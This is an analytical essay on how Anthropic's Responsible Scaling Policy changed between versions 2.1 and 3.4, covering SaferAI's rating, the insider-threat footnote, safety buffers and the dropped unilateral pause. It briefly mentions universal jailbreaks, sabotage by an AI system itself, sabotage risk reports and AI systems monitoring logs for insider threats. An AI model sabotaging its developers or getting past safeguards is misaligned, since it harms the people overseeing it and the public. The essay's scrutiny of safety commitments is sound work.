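The rule on insiders is in a footnote. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it changed these phrases to "basic insider risk" and "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

"Sophisticated" here refers to access, not skill. An insider is sophisticated if they have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A basic insider has neither. ASL-3 therefore no longer had to stop theft by the employees best placed to commit it. Anthropic called the number who might be capable of it "relatively small" but gave no figure, and it didn't explain which systems count.

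TIME reported that Anthropic had removed its commitments to tackle insider threats before releasing models of this calibre. That is too broad, since the controls on other staff remained. Stelling and colleagues write that the standard went from resisting "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to resisting "sophisticated insiders" and "state-compromised insiders". They are right that it became weaker, but the new standard excludes those last two groups rather than promising to stop them.

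Siméon Campos of SaferAI told TIME that changing the policy days before the release was "very bad process". Stelling and colleagues add that Anthropic did not justify the change, and that this also kept its score down.

Anthropic did give its reasons, in the changelog at the end of version 2.2. For weapons, it argues that the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considers a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, more likely to lead to this than theft of the model's weights. For models that can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, it argues that the main danger is sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

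Neither argument is fully convincing. A single employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give everyone a model without safeguards, so the small number of possible thieves is not very reassuring. Organised criminals, whom Anthropic still promised to keep out, could also hack or bribe an employee with access. The same policy also requires ASL-3 security for models that can replace a researcher, which is odd if their theft hardly matters.

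Anthropic also didn't explain the timing. An obvious suspicion is that its security would have failed the old standard, but the changelog doesn't show whether it would have. If Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 at once, the policy already allowed its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer to approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. Campos's complaint about process is therefore stronger than SaferAI's complaint about a missing justification.

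Anthropic was still working on insider threats. In October 2024, it published non-binding plans to end lasting high-privilege access to the model weights and to require a colleague's approval for temporary access. These measures address the same employees that it later excluded from the standard. When it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, Anthropic said it would keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats". None of this is in the safety framework, so it earned little or no credit in the rating.

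### Escalation, the safety buffer and pauses

SaferAI's other objection is that Anthropic dropped parts of the first version of the policy. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 1.0 mentioned planning for a pause and had a more detailed procedure for escalating problems, including a quantitative safety buffer. They say version 2.2 would have scored higher if Anthropic had kept these. Yet in the same summary they commend Anthropic for clearly outlining its escalation procedures.

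Anthropic dropped the buffer, a sixfold safety margin in its tests, in version 2.0 of its policy after failing to apply it consistently. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It judged the risk minimal for the time being but conceded that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

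Under version 2.2, Anthropic makes informal forecasts of how much further training would improve a model's test results. If a model is just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer may restrict further training until ASL-3 measures are in place. These provisions are vaguer than a sixfold buffer, and an outsider can't check them in the same way. But restoring the sixfold figure would have raised Anthropic's score even if it still had no reliable way to measure the margin.

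The complaint about pauses needs qualifying because, although the policy lost some of the planning for a pause, version 2.2 still commits Anthropic to pausing. If a model in training becomes as capable as one that requires ASL-3 security, Anthropic must stop training until that security is in place. Anthropic also promises to prepare staff and write procedures for such pauses, for stolen weights and for severe jailbreaks.

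Anthropic also promises to run exercises for these incidents. SaferAI gave Anthropic 50% for escalation and the chipmaker NVIDIA 75%, highlighting NVIDIA's commitment to "regular safety drills". NVIDIA's wording is firmer about how often the drills take place, but the promises are similar enough that the 25-point gap is debatable.

### What the changes cost

SaferAI's weights allow a rough estimate of how much these changes lowered Anthropic's score, though Stelling and colleagues do not publish one. The figures below come from multiplying those weights, and the choice of criteria is partly a guess. Anthropic got 50% on all four criteria, and the last column shows how much its score would rise if each mark went up one step, to 75%.

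| What was weakened | Most closely related criterion | Share of total score | Gain at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against insiders | Security level required at each capability threshold | 0.9% | 0.2 points |
| Escalation procedure | Escalation in case of incidents | 1.6% | 0.4 points |
| Safety buffer | Allowance for later improvements to a model | 0.8% | 0.2 points |
| Planning for a pause | Policy on halting development | 3.3% | 0.8 points |
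| All four | | 6.4% | 1.6 points |

On this estimate, Anthropic would have scored about 36% without the changes. SaferAI may also have lowered its mark for how precisely Anthropic defines its security measures. One step on that criterion is worth another 0.7 points, which would bring the score without the changes to about 37%. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would have been about three points instead of about one.

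TIME attributed the lower score to a change Anthropic made just before releasing Claude 4. Only the insider footnote fits that explanation. The changes to the buffer, escalation and pauses date from the October 2024 rewrite, which SaferAI called a step backwards, and the changelogs for versions 2.1 and 2.2 list no further changes to them.

The footnote probably lowered Anthropic's score by 0.2 points, or 0.9 if it also affected the mark for security measures, out of a total fall of three to nine points. TIME's explanation is therefore correct but overstates the footnote's effect. The objection to the footnote is that Anthropic lowered a security requirement just before it had to meet it, which would matter even if the footnote had not affected the score.

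### What Anthropic told reporters in 2025

Anthropic did not immediately respond when TIME asked for comment on the July rating. Its most direct defence of its revisions came two months earlier, in response to a different complaint. On 22 May 2025, the day Claude Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of breaking its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

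An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy does define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but pointed out that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the policy did not include. These are tests that would show a model approaching the threshold.

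Both sides have a point. In version 2.2, Anthropic describes the capabilities that would call for ASL-4, such as giving substantial help to a state's weapons programme, but mostly leaves the ASL-4 safeguards for a future update. In version 2.1, it had formally dropped its promise to define each level in advance, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. The changelog recorded this, but Obsolete noted that the main version history on Anthropic's website did not flag it clearly.

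Obsolete also asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson denied that the policy "can be updated at any time". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

This answers the charge that Anthropic changes its policy casually, but every step takes place inside the company or with a body that can only advise. Obsolete also questioned the progress of the Trust, which was due to appoint three of five directors by November 2024. In May 2025, Anthropic's website listed only four directors in total.

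### Version 3 and the end of the unilateral pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy SaferAI had rated with version 3.0, which dropped the company's promise to hold back a dangerous model until adequate safeguards were in place. The promise had included a narrow exception for cases where a competitor had already gone ahead without such safeguards. Anthropic said the new version was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

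Anthropic explains its reasoning in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a minor revision from April. It argues that the overall danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the latter on its own.

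Version 2.2 required Anthropic to protect a model's weights from theft by state-level attackers if the model could dramatically speed up AI progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic recommends roughly that level of security to the industry for models that automate AI research. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, but does not guarantee that it will reach that level.

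Anthropic also returns to insider threats, but only for the stage when AI can replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. It recommends that at this stage even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including a company's chief executive, should gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to log all critical AI development activity and have AI systems search the logs for suspicious behaviour. This goes well beyond the footnote of May 2025.

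Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations involving models this capable. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

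Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the new version in an essay on LessWrong, which Stelling and colleagues cite for the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. A company that must stop when it finds a danger has a reason not to find it. Risk was also becoming harder to assess. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but it admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

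That admission can also support the critics, because Anthropic was approaching a policy threshold when it rewrote the policy, as it had been in May 2025. However, Anthropic did allow some scrutiny of the risk. It had already promised to publish reports on possible sabotage by its most capable models, and it released one for Opus 4.6 in the month of the rewrite.

The central objection to version 3 is that it makes one company's caution depend on that of other companies. Stelling and colleagues describe this problem in several companies' safety frameworks. If each company measures its risk relative to its competitors', one company that lowers its standards lowers the baseline for all of them. They also cite a counterargument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards.

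Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, but it doesn't fully explain why the company needed to act when it did. In version 3.1, Anthropic says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. To prepare for it, Anthropic gave up a general promise, even though it already had an exception for that situation.

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* connected the change to politics. On the day Anthropic announced version 3.0, news broke that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pressing the company to give the military unrestricted access to Claude. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because Hegseth's reported demand was about how the military could use Claude, while the promise Anthropic dropped was about when it would stop building or releasing models.

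SaferAI's response was mild. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally, but they contrast this with unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. They take Anthropic's extensive published reasoning as proof that companies can revise their safety frameworks more openly. They also say the change illustrates how much flexibility companies keep.

### What remains of the commitments SaferAI rated

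Stelling and colleagues mention version 3 of the policy in their 2026 revision but still score version 2.2, so Anthropic's 34% score applies to a policy that is no longer in force. The table compares some of the rated commitments with version 3.1.

| Commitment in version 2.2 | SaferAI's mark | In version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full testing after fourfold growth in effective compute or six months of other improvements | 100% | Replaced by risk reports every three to six months |
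| Protection for staff who speak up | 90% | Kept and extended |
| Sharing information with government and industry | 90% | No promise to notify the US government about models that need stronger safeguards |
| Testing as hard as an attacker would | 75% | No specific methods |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | 75% | Kept |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 75% | Kept, with a larger role |
| Yearly outside review | 75% | Kept, still limited to procedure |
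| Procedures and exercises for incidents | 50% | Not included |

Most of the governance commitments remain. Staff can now report breaches to at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic still promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage safety complaints. Many of the dropped commitments concern testing and emergencies. Some of these may continue in separate documents, which Anthropic says it will use to meet legal requirements.

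The loss of the testing schedule could affect Anthropic's rank. SaferAI gave 50% to Magic, a smaller AI company that promises tests every quarter but sets no trigger based on computing power. If Anthropic's new schedule also earned 50%, the company's total would fall by 0.6 points, more than half of its lead over OpenAI. A lower score for its pause policy could erase the rest of that lead.

Anthropic could win back some points with its risk reports. In each one, it must explain how it chose which threats to assess, estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, and say whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also discuss any missed goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of planned improvements. These goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken them merely because it can't meet them. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported achieving two,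 including launching its security research projects.

If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing risks that other developers already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Under version 2.2, Anthropic only had to inform the Trust of such decisions. In version 3.2, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps the same overall structure.

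These reviews would address one of SaferAI's main complaints, because they cover Anthropic's reasoning and the level of risk as well as its procedures. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their criticism, as long as they protect confidential information. SaferAI scored all twelve companies 0% on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, so letting reviewers publish might earn Anthropic the first points on that criterion. But Anthropic must commission a review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk. For other reports, it promises only to "work toward" regular outside review.
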